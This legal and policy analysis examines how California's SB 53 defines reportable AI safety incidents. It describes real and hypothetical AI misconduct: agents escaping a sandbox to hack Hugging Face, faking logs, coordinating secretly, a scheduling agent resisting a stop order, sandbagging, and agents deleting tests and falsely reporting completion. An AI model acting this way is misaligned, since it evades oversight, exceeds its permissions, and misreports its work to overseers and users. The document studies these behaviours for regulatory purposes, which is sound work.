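OpenAI's loss-of-control risk category includes both a model evading its developer's or user's controls and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53 lists those crimes separately from evading control. OpenAI's framework doesn't link this category to incident reporting, but if OpenAI used it to decide what to report, an agent that assaulted someone on its own initiative would count as a loss of control even if an operator could have stopped it. The framework also sets the casualty threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 "fatalities", though only as one example of severe harm, while the Act counts serious injuries as well.

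The company also sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk and calls most of that scheme exploratory. The tiers measure a model's capabilities, such as evading detection during tests. They don't help much to classify an event, because a model in the lowest tier can still ignore an instruction and injure someone.

xAI promises to monitor for "critical incidents or imminent threats" but does not define either. It looks for them in its internal tests, live monitoring, staff reports, user feedback and public comments on X. If it finds one, it may revoke users' access or temporarily shut down a system, and it will give the authorities a copy of its incident report when the law requires one. An earlier version by xAI (2025) was tied more closely to California. It declared that it complied with SB 53 and that the risks it covered included catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

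Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists loss of control, which Meta announced as a new section, as one of three areas of catastrophic risk. It commits the company to "reporting critical incidents as appropriate", which leaves much to the company's judgment. Meta also intends to update a model's public preparedness report if the model is involved in a major incident. The public could learn more from these updates than it does under SB 53, because reports to Cal OES are confidential.

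Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses neither "critical safety incident" nor "loss of control". Its closest equivalent to "loss of control" is a threshold for models that might end up "significantly undermining human control". It mentions detecting, responding to or reporting incidents in its areas of risk, but gives no procedure. A few months before this version appeared, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at the company. Google DeepMind goes further than the statute in one respect: it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, which could happen before anyone is hurt. The fifth limb that the drafters removed in September 2025 would have made a similar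 warning compulsory.

Anthropic complies through its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Anthropic says the framework covers the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control and explains how the company responds to safety incidents. A separate Anthropic policy proposal (2026), which recommends rules for governments, also defines a critical safety incident. Its definition repeats the statute's third limb almost word for word and does not explain loss of control. The same proposal drops the injury requirement for stolen weights, so Anthropic evidently did not copy the statute out of habit and seems to have been content with the third limb as it stands.

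The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the five companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. It was criticizing risk management generally, but vague terms for incidents have a similar effect. Two companies could treat the same event differently and each believe in good faith that it had obeyed the law. Cal OES will see the difference only if at least one files a report.

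### An agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model to fill gaps in its surgery schedule. The agent may move routine operations, but it must ask a nurse before moving an urgent one. One evening it postpones an urgent appendix operation until the next day without asking. The table applies the three meanings to different versions of what happens next.

| What happens | Outside its instructions | Not stoppable in time | Lasting loss | Must the developer report? |
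|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice in the morning and restore the schedule at once, but the appendix has ruptured overnight. | Yes | No | No | Only on the widest meaning |
| A nurse notices within minutes, orders the agent to stop and removes its access. It keeps changing the schedule through another account for six hours, and the appendix ruptures because of the delay. | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
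| The agent resists in the same way, but surgeons ignore the schedule and operate on time. The hospital spends $400,000 repairing its records. | Yes | Yes | No | No, because nobody is hurt |
| The agent had an administrator's permission to postpone the operation, and the appendix ruptures. | No | No | No | No, because nobody lost control |

In the second version, the hospital lost control, but the developer could have blocked the hospital's account at any time if it had known. The answer is therefore only "probably", because it depends on whether a user's loss of control counts.

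The timing of the rupture could also matter. Suppose a scan shows that the appendix burst after the agent moved the operation but before the nurse told it to stop. Under the widest meaning, the hospital lost control when the agent changed the schedule, so the loss of control could still have caused the injury. Under the middle meaning, the hospital lost control only when it could no longer stop the agent, and by then the patient was already hurt. If the appendix would have burst even if the operation had happened on time, the developer has nothing to report under either meaning.

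The developer may not learn of the injury for a while, because SB 53 does not require the hospital to notify it. OpenAI lists user feedback and the press among its ways of detecting incidents, and the developer might well learn of the injury from one of these. If the agent was still postponing urgent operations when the developer found out, the 24-hour rule would apply.

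## A model that deceives its developer

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer may have to report such an incident even if it has harmed nobody.

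The case for early reports is that a model that misleads its supervisors can also hide whatever else it does wrong. In June 2025, the working group warned that sufficiently capable AI systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives" and get around their safeguards. Legislative staff quoted the warning in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) to explain why the state should hear about risks inside companies before they release a model.

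### A model instead of an event

Read literally, the deception part of the definition makes the model itself the critical safety incident, because it describes "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques". The other three parts describe events, such as a theft, a harm or a loss of control. The difference is probably careless drafting, since the Act elsewhere refers to incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, which makes little sense if the incident is the model.

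The wording makes it hard to date an incident. Suppose an agent working inside a company misleads its monitors on 3 February and again on 10 March, and engineers work out what happened on 20 April. The report has to give the date of the incident, which could be 3 February, when the deception began, or 10 March, if only the second episode showed that the risk had materially increased. The deadline is 5 May either way, because it runs from the date of discovery.

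The Act is also unclear about how to count incidents when a model deceives its developer repeatedly. If the incident is the model, a hundred deceptions by the same model are one incident, and any updates after the first report are optional. The Act doesn't specify whether a fine-tuned version counts as the same model. If each deception is an incident, the developer must file a hundred reports, and a large developer that filed none would risk a separate penalty for each. A sensible compromise would be to report a pattern of similar conduct once and to report again when the model deceives in a new way.

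### What counts as deception

People usually call a statement deceptive only if the speaker meant to mislead. Philosophers dispute whether a model can intend anything, and a developer won't settle that question in the 15 days it has to report an incident. Under federal consumer law, an advertisement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers, whatever the advertiser intended. If a court took the same approach to SB 53, any false statement that was likely to mislead the developer could be a deceptive technique.

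The model must use a deceptive technique "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which most naturally describes a purpose. A model that loses track of which files it changed may give its developer a false account and cause a monitor to miss something, but it has only made a mistake. Without some requirement of purpose, this part of the definition would cover many ordinary errors. The developer has to infer the purpose from the model's conduct, much as a court infers a defendant's intent.

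In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR scores an agent's deceptiveness by the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users, discouraging them from investigating a falsehood, or erasing evidence. A developer can look for all of these in its records without a theory of machine intention. It can also check whether the model had the correct information when it gave a false account, and whether the model behaves differently when nobody appears to be checking.

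Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is often the best evidence of their purpose. METR found that the most advanced models relied on it for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. But companies also told METR about cases where the reasoning was misleading. So innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence of honesty, though a written plan to hide something is still strong evidence of deception.

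Under the purpose requirement, a failed attempt can also count. If a monitor catches an agent trying to conceal its work, the agent has still used deceptive techniques to subvert the monitoring, although its failure may suggest a smaller risk.

### Whose controls, and which ones

The model must deceive its developer. The committee's analysis describes how GPT-4, during testing, told a worker on the TaskRabbit website that it was a person with impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. That wouldn't meet this condition, because GPT-4 deceived the worker rather than its developer. A model that lies to a paying customer doesn't meet it either, unless it also deceives the developer. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to the control of a model's "developer or user", but the deception provision mentions only the developer, so the omission of users looks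 deliberate.

Deceiving an engineer who uses the model at work for its developer presumably counts as deceiving the developer, since a company can be deceived only through its staff and systems. If she works instead for a rival laboratory that has licensed the model, the rival has nothing to report, even if it is a frontier developer itself, because the controls must belong to the model's own developer. The case of an outside evaluator is less clear, but if the developer hired the evaluator to check the model, one could argue that misleading the evaluator subverts the developer's monitoring.

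The Act does not define "controls or monitoring" either. The phrase clearly includes limits on what an agent can access and systems that scan its work for misconduct. It is less clear whether the phrase includes ordinary quality checks, such as code review. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it used its model Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding inside the company. When a model writes software that its developer relies on for security, the people who review that code are controlling the model as well as checking its work. Code review is much harder to describe as a control on the model when the software has no security role, such as a cafeteria's ordering page.

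A company that rarely monitors its agents will have fewer incidents of this kind, because its models have less monitoring to subvert, and it will discover fewer of the incidents it does have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding the company's after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. Anthropic may now find more to report than a competitor that monitors less, even if their models behave identically.

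### The evaluation exclusion

Developers often test whether a model will deceive when given a reason and an opportunity. In a follow-up to its 2025 work on models that resorted to blackmail, Anthropic described simulations in which agents secretly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence later decisions. It called the results early warning signs, not real-world incidents. Without an exclusion for such tests, the companies that test most thoroughly for deception could have the most to report, which would give them a reason to test less.

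The exclusion applies to deception in "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The definition is less clear about a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of something else, in training or in ordinary internal use.

One answer is that all of these can count as incidents. The Legislature excluded only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", though it could have excluded all evaluations. A test of programming skill is designed to elicit good programs rather than deception. Training is not an evaluation in the usual sense, and trainers generally design tasks to elicit good work. Internal use is even less like the excluded evaluations, and the form for incident reports includes a question about whether an incident was associated with it. The state also has the most reason to hear about unexpected deception, because nobody arranged for it to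 happen.

The other answer depends on a broad reading of "context". An evaluation often has several purposes, and testers who measure programming skill may also watch for cheating. Training includes a huge number of graded exercises, and developers use many of them to find and correct bad behavior. A developer could argue that all this is part of one process for drawing out a model's faults before release, and that the state does not need a report every time the process works. The argument is reasonable for a test meant partly to reveal deception. It is weak for other tests and for most training, and it hardly applies to internal use, where the company relies on the model to do real work.

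The first answer fits the statute's wording better. It would not necessarily overwhelm Cal OES with reports, because deception is reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and most cheating on a programming test does not.

The scope of the exclusion matters in tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help make a pathogen, and the model deliberately gives poor answers to appear harmless. This is known as sandbagging, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats one form of it as a possible route to catastrophic harm. The deception may also have undermined the developer's decision about which safeguards the model needs. If the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, it doesn't apply here, because this test was designed to measure biological skill. If it covers any test, the developer could keep the deception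 to itself.

Reading the exclusion narrowly leaves developers with a practical problem, because they can have far more test transcripts than they can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests of hacking skill. Anthropic missed one of them, from January 2026, when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These cases are not evidence that the models deceived Anthropic, but a deception could go unnoticed just as long, and the 15 days would not begin until somebody discovered it.

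Under the exclusion, conduct in a qualifying test is not an incident, but a developer can still use the test's results as evidence. If a model later conceals its work during internal use, earlier tests showing how well it can deceive people may help establish that the concealment was dangerous.

### What developers and evaluators have found

Models mislead people outside tests built to provoke deception, though the best figures concern users, not developers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding agent sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session against detailed rubrics and classed misconduct as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

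| Severe misconduct | Public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In the public dataset, these percentages are roughly 90 sessions of each kind. The gap between the two sources suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what, so the 2 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for work inside a frontier developer. The agents were also mostly misleading users or weakening users' checks, which is not enough to meet the deception part of the definition. Still, agents write so much of the world's software that a 2 percent rate would mean a large number of sessions.

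METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to what this part of the definition covers. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

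METR wrote in its summary of the evidence that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have done so. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both deception and exceeding the agent's permitted scope. The catalogue cannot show how common such conduct is, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Some cases also came from METR's own tests rather than ordinary use.

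The companies had some influence over what METR published about them. They could redact their private information and leave the project without public notice, and METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The published account may therefore be somewhat more favorable to the companies than the full evidence.

*OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed details in September of models fabricating information and hiding things from testers. OpenAI added that it did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Whether the evaluation exclusion covers deception like this depends on what the test was for.

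Most of the deception that METR and Zhang describe seems to have helped an agent look successful. Such deception is a problem for anyone who relies on the agent's work, but it will rarely show that a catastrophe has become more likely.

### Materially increased catastrophic risk

The last condition can mean that the deception itself made a catastrophe more likely, for example because the model tricked an engineer into removing a safeguard. It can also mean that the deception revealed a greater risk than the developer had recognized. The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes this part of the definition as covering "deceptive behavior that increases catastrophic risks", which fits the first meaning. But the second meaning fits the statute's word, "demonstrates", better, because a model can demonstrate a danger that was already there. For example, if a model hides a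 trivial error from a sophisticated monitor, the developer learns that the monitor may also miss something serious. The second meaning also gives the state more warning.

An increase also requires a baseline, and the Act does not supply one. A developer might compare the risk with its most recent assessment, but that baseline can change. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, one step higher. In the August report, Anthropic also argues that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low. If a developer already expects a certain kind of deception, another example may not change its estimate, so the deceptions it knows best would be the least likely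 to qualify. A better baseline would be the same model without the tendency to deceive, because that baseline does not change when the developer lowers its expectations.

"Materially" sets a minimum increase in risk but doesn't specify how large it is. If a deception shows that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is two in a million rather than one in a million, the risk has doubled, which sounds material, but it is still tiny. The developer could argue, as under the catastrophic-risk limb, that a chance this small is not a material risk. A jump from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would be much harder to dismiss as immaterial.

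The developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, and often the only one, because Cal OES will not usually know about incidents the developer decides not to report. The Attorney General could challenge a large developer's decision not to report in court, but would first need to learn of it, perhaps from an employee, and would then rely mostly on the company's own documents.

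Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, considers abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people cannot read, which help to show how dangerous a deception is. But a model that is very good at deception might also distort the tests, which limits the evidence in those documents. In its February report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6's deception capabilities did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". A developer has to make that judgment before it can rely on other evidence from the model's behavior, and the judgment gets harder as models improve.

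In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

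The review is not about SB 53, but its findings matter for the law's deception provision. If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough, a deception that is harmless in one model could be reportable in its successor. And if a company's methods might not detect a higher risk, the company could honestly conclude that a deception did not demonstrate increased risk when it did.

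Companies also have reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. Nathan Calvin, who had advocated for SB 1047, criticized Anthropic for a letter to Congress about Claude's unauthorized access to outside systems. The letter said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A developer that explains away a deception this way has, by its own account, nothing to report, and the public may never see its reasoning.

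### Three cases

Researchers might test a model for deception by telling it, in a simulated office, that the company will soon replace it, and giving it access to what look like its own performance records. If the model alters the records and denies it, the developer does not have to report this as a critical safety incident, even if the result is alarming, because the researchers designed the test to elicit this behavior. A large developer may still have to describe the result in its next transparency report if the test was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment for a new model.

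**A false account of routine coding.** An engineer at a frontier developer asks an agent to convert 40 software tests for the company's billing system. The agent deletes one that it cannot convert and reports that it has converted them all. Zhang describes a very similar episode, in which the agent mentioned the deleted test in its reasoning but left it out of its summary for the user. The agent has deceived its developer, and the evaluation exclusion doesn't apply because this is real work. But a test of billing software is barely a control on the agent, and deleting it does not make a catastrophe more likely, so the developer need not report the incident. The developer might have to report it if the deleted test checked the software that monitors the company's agents.

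**Concealment from monitoring during internal use.** An agent doing research for its developer does part of its work where the company's monitoring won't record it, and gives a false explanation when a supervisor asks about the gap. Engineers confirm the concealment on 1 June. Nobody is hurt, and the hidden work is an unauthorized shortcut on an ordinary task. The incident clearly meets every condition except the last.

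Whether the concealment demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk depends on what else the developer knows about the model. If earlier tests showed that the model could carry out a major cyberattack, and the developer was relying on monitoring to prevent one, the developer should report the concealment. If the model has no such abilities, the developer probably doesn't have to report it. If only deception that itself raises the risk counts, the developer could argue that a shortcut on an ordinary task didn't raise it, however capable the model is.

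The developer might take until 1 July to finish its analysis. As with stolen weights, the deadline then depends on what "discovering" means. The report is due on 16 June if knowing the facts is enough, and on 16 July if the developer must also have concluded that they qualify as an incident. The earlier date is safer. If the developer decides that the concealment was not an incident, Cal OES may still learn something about it from the regular summaries of internal-use risk. A large developer's framework has to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", but a summary could arrive three months later and need not describe the episode.

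## The 2026 Hugging Face breach tested against the definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. That conclusion is almost certainly right under three of the definition's four parts, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the losses were small. It is much less certain under the part that covers deception, and some of the best evidence on that part became public only after Cal OES gave its view.

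### The attack and its disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the test as a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model that was more capable. To see their full ability, OpenAI's researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

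The sandbox had one connection to the outside, an internal service that fetched software from public sites. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

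About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They took more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face first reported that these took place within hours, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, puts the length of the attack at about two and a half days.

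Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

Mission Local reported that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, before the attack. The Attorney General alleges that in the weeks leading up to the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

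### What Cal OES concluded

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local's account of the hearing includes no reasons. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this breach fell below the threshold.

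Snow gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether he meant the casualty and damage figures, the whole definition or the computing threshold for a frontier model. Arnold and Llerena are very probably right to treat the models as frontier models. If Snow meant only the casualty and damage figures, he overlooked the part of the definition that covers deception, which requires no harm.

Snow spoke at the hearing more than two weeks before two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report on the agents' behavior in late August. The groups found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Cal OES may have known this already, since a state agency can question a company privately, but it does not appear to have explained publicly how the finding affects its conclusion.

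### The limbs that require harm

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents copied or altered the weights of a frontier model. Even if they had, the definition's provision on model weights would apply only if someone was injured as a result.

The loss-of-control limb also requires a death or bodily injury, so it fails for the same reason, even though OpenAI almost certainly lost control of its agents. The Attorney General's complaint calls the episode a loss of control, and OpenAI has used the same description for other failures during testing. The event probably fits even the middle meaning of the phrase, under which the people responsible cannot stop a model in time. That reading is open to the objection that OpenAI never tried to stop the agents because it wasn't watching them closely enough, though the objection is weak if the agents were hiding their activity.

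Under the catastrophic-risk limb, the definition lists the kind of conduct the agents engaged in, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". The attack also took place while OpenAI was developing and using the models, and the definition covers both activities.

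On the strict reading of this limb, the harm itself has to cross one of the thresholds, 50 casualties or $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena describe "limited monetary harm and no physical injury", which is far below both, so on this reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

On the broad reading, a small harm counts if the event could foreseeably have become a catastrophe. Many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, so an attacker with control of its servers might be able to spread malicious code to all of them, which could conceivably cause over $1 billion in damage. But these agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, not sabotage an industry's software, so a developer could reasonably conclude that this attack was unlikely to cause that much damage. Snow's statement is slight evidence that Cal OES prefers the strict reading, or at least that it doesn't ask developers to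 speculate about what an attack might have become.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Escaping from a sandbox is not in itself deception, because an agent can defeat controls without deceiving anyone. The agents also used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, which is deceptive, but this part of the definition requires deception against the model's own developer, and the agents deceived Hugging Face.

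Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information. They also saw a possible innocent explanation, that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. Public reports as of July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The faked logs change this considerably. A company reads its logs to find out what its agents have done, so an agent that falsifies its log gives its developer a false account, even if software reads the logs instead of a person. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely primarily on other AI systems to watch models under test or on written instructions to restrain them. If misleading an automated monitor did not count as deceiving the developer, this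 part of the definition would leave out much of the monitoring that developers do.

OpenAI could still dispute that the agents meant to undermine its oversight. This part of the definition covers deception "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring, and an agent might fake a log entry only to make a stolen answer look like honest work. Mission Local's summary does not specify which entries the agents faked or what the changes concealed. If the changes hid the escape or the attack, they were clearly meant to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. If they hid only the cheating, the definition applies only if a test of dangerous abilities is part of a developer's "monitoring". It probably is, because developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

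The secret messages are weaker evidence of deception. Agents that leave each other notes may be dividing up work, and the notes would be secret in the sense that OpenAI's staff did not know about them. The messages become evidence of deception if the agents chose the message board to avoid being seen.

This part of the definition requires only that "a frontier model" use deceptive techniques. All the agents ran on the same few models, so the requirement can be met even if most of the 1,200 agents faked nothing.

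### Whether the test puts the breach outside the law

KQED and Mission Local both described SB 53's exclusion for evaluations too broadly. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described the reporting rules as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

The exclusion appears only in the deception limb. If an agent under test had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the loss-of-control limb would still have applied. The Legislature also required every report to state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. That requirement would have little purpose if everything a model did before release were exempt.

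Even within the deception part of the definition, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the use of deceptive techniques against the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena note that, to their knowledge, the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. On that reading, the exclusion does not apply.

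OpenAI could, however, reasonably argue that the faked logs were behavior a hacking test tends to bring out, directed at the wrong target. It had switched off the filters so that the models would act like skilled attackers. Hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a test that encourages a model to act like one may also encourage it to falsify records.

The problem with this argument is that the test targeted a different behavior, and a test can produce behavior it was not designed to elicit. A bank that hires people to test its vault expects them to try the locks, but not to doctor its security footage and rob the shop next door. The exclusion also makes sense only for results that a developer set out to obtain, because the developer learns from those how a model behaves under conditions it arranged. OpenAI, however, was surprised by what its agents did.

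It is also doubtful that the whole episode happened in "the context of an evaluation". The agents were still trying to pass the test when they attacked Hugging Face, so in one sense the evaluation had not ended. But by then they were operating on the open internet, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. If an evaluation lasts as long as the model keeps pursuing its goal, the developer's exemption would grow the further the model got from its intended environment.

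### Whether the breach showed an increased risk of catastrophe

The last condition is that the deception must have occurred "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part of the limb to satisfy. They accept that a model with autonomous hacking skills is more dangerous than one without them, but point out that most improvements in AI also make models more dangerous. They also regard a breach with little financial damage and no injuries as far from the disasters the statute describes.

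This is a fair objection to treating the agents' hacking skill as the increase in risk. OpenAI ran the test to measure that skill and must have expected a good deal of it. But the breach also exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's ability to contain and monitor its models. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company, and OpenAI found out from the victim. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe named in the Act. If a developer discovers that it can miss one for days, such an attack could get much further than it had assumed.

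OpenAI came close to admitting this in its July announcement. It wrote that the incident pointed to the need to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections against hacking during tests and its "monitoring during internal testing". The last of these is relevant here because this limb is about monitoring.

Whether the breach meets the definition depends largely on how closely the deception must be connected to the danger. If faked logs helped the agents stay hidden while they escaped or attacked, the manner of the deception demonstrates the risk. If OpenAI missed the attack only because nobody was looking, the breach still reveals a serious danger, but the deception had little to do with it. There is little evidence on this point. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards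 worked.

The Attorney General argues that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. This helps to show that the risk was foreseeable, as the definition of catastrophic risk requires. But OpenAI could reply that a danger everyone could foresee already existed, so the breach did not demonstrate any increase in risk. That reply works only if the increase is measured against what the developer should have expected. The risk did increase relative to what OpenAI apparently expected, or relative to the same models without the tendency to deceive.

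On the evidence now public, there is a good case that OpenAI had to report the breach if the faked logs concealed the escape or the attack. The case is weaker if they concealed only cheating. Either way, a court might find the link to a catastrophe too remote. Arnold and Llerena's uncertainty was justified in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the logs.

The deadline would depend on what OpenAI knew and when. It had connected the attack to its own agents by 21 July, so if it also knew about the faked logs by then, a report was due by 5 August at the latest. If it found them only while METR and Redwood were investigating, the 15-day reporting period began later, possibly after the hearing.

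The Act did not require a report, but OpenAI's public announcement already went into more detail than the Act requires. A report would therefore have been little extra burden for the company and would have given the state little new information. Arnold and Llerena list the facts that would have helped officials judge the breach, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how strongly the test rewarded success and how long OpenAI took to respond. The Act does not require developers to report any of these.

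### The same facts under SB 1047

Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have applied to the breach, and he is very probably right. The bill covered an event if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm by one of four means, and the breach clearly fits two of them. The agents autonomously did something that no user had requested, and the sandbox, a technical control, failed.

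OpenAI's researchers asked the agents to solve a hacking exercise, and that request did not extend to hacking a third party. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were still doing what they were asked, because they were trying to solve the test. But the failure of controls would have been enough to meet the definition even without the autonomous behavior.

The remaining condition was also easier to meet than the one in SB 53, because even a small increase in risk arguably sufficed. While the agents were loose, they were highly capable of hacking, their filters were switched off, and they had access to the internet with nobody at OpenAI controlling them. That plainly made a destructive cyberattack more likely than if they had stayed in the sandbox. The increase lasted only until somebody stopped them, but the bill did not require a lasting one.

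The narrowing of SB 53 during 2025 matters here as much as the veto. The table shows how three texts would apply to the breach, assuming the models met each text's size requirements.

| Text | Best grounds for a report | Main doubt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Autonomous behavior and failure of a technical control | Whether a brief increase in risk is enough | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours |
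| SB 53, July 2025 | Deception of the developer, or loss of control that damages property | What the faked logs concealed, and whether Hugging Face's losses were property damage | Probably a report to the Attorney General within 15 days |
| SB 53, enacted | Deception of the developer | Whether the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain, though Cal OES concluded that no report was due |

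If the drafters had kept the July wording, SB 53 would probably have covered the breach without reviving SB 1047.

Wiener's view seems to have hardened over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, and that he had worked with the governor to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful". By September, Mission Local was listing him among those who thought that vetoing SB 1047 had been a mistake. He could believe that and still think SB 53 was the best law he could get after the veto. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said of the people who had called his concerns science fiction, though he was also running for Congress and had an obvious interest in having been right.

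An SB 1047 report about the attack itself would have added only a formal notice of what OpenAI had already made public. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its agents were responsible, so the latest possible deadline for the report was 24 July, and it had publicly acknowledged their role by then.

If OpenAI staff saw evidence in May or June that agents had escaped, SB 1047 might have required the company to warn the Attorney General before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's 72-hour deadline started once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that a safety incident had occurred. Evidence in a log that nobody had read would not have started the deadline, and OpenAI maintains that it became aware of the loss of control only after the attack.

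The larger claims for SB 1047 concern its other provisions. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take additional measures against losses of control. An unnamed former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that it would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. Both claims are plausible but hard to test. An auditor might have noticed the weakness in the sandbox, or might have checked only the company's written policies.

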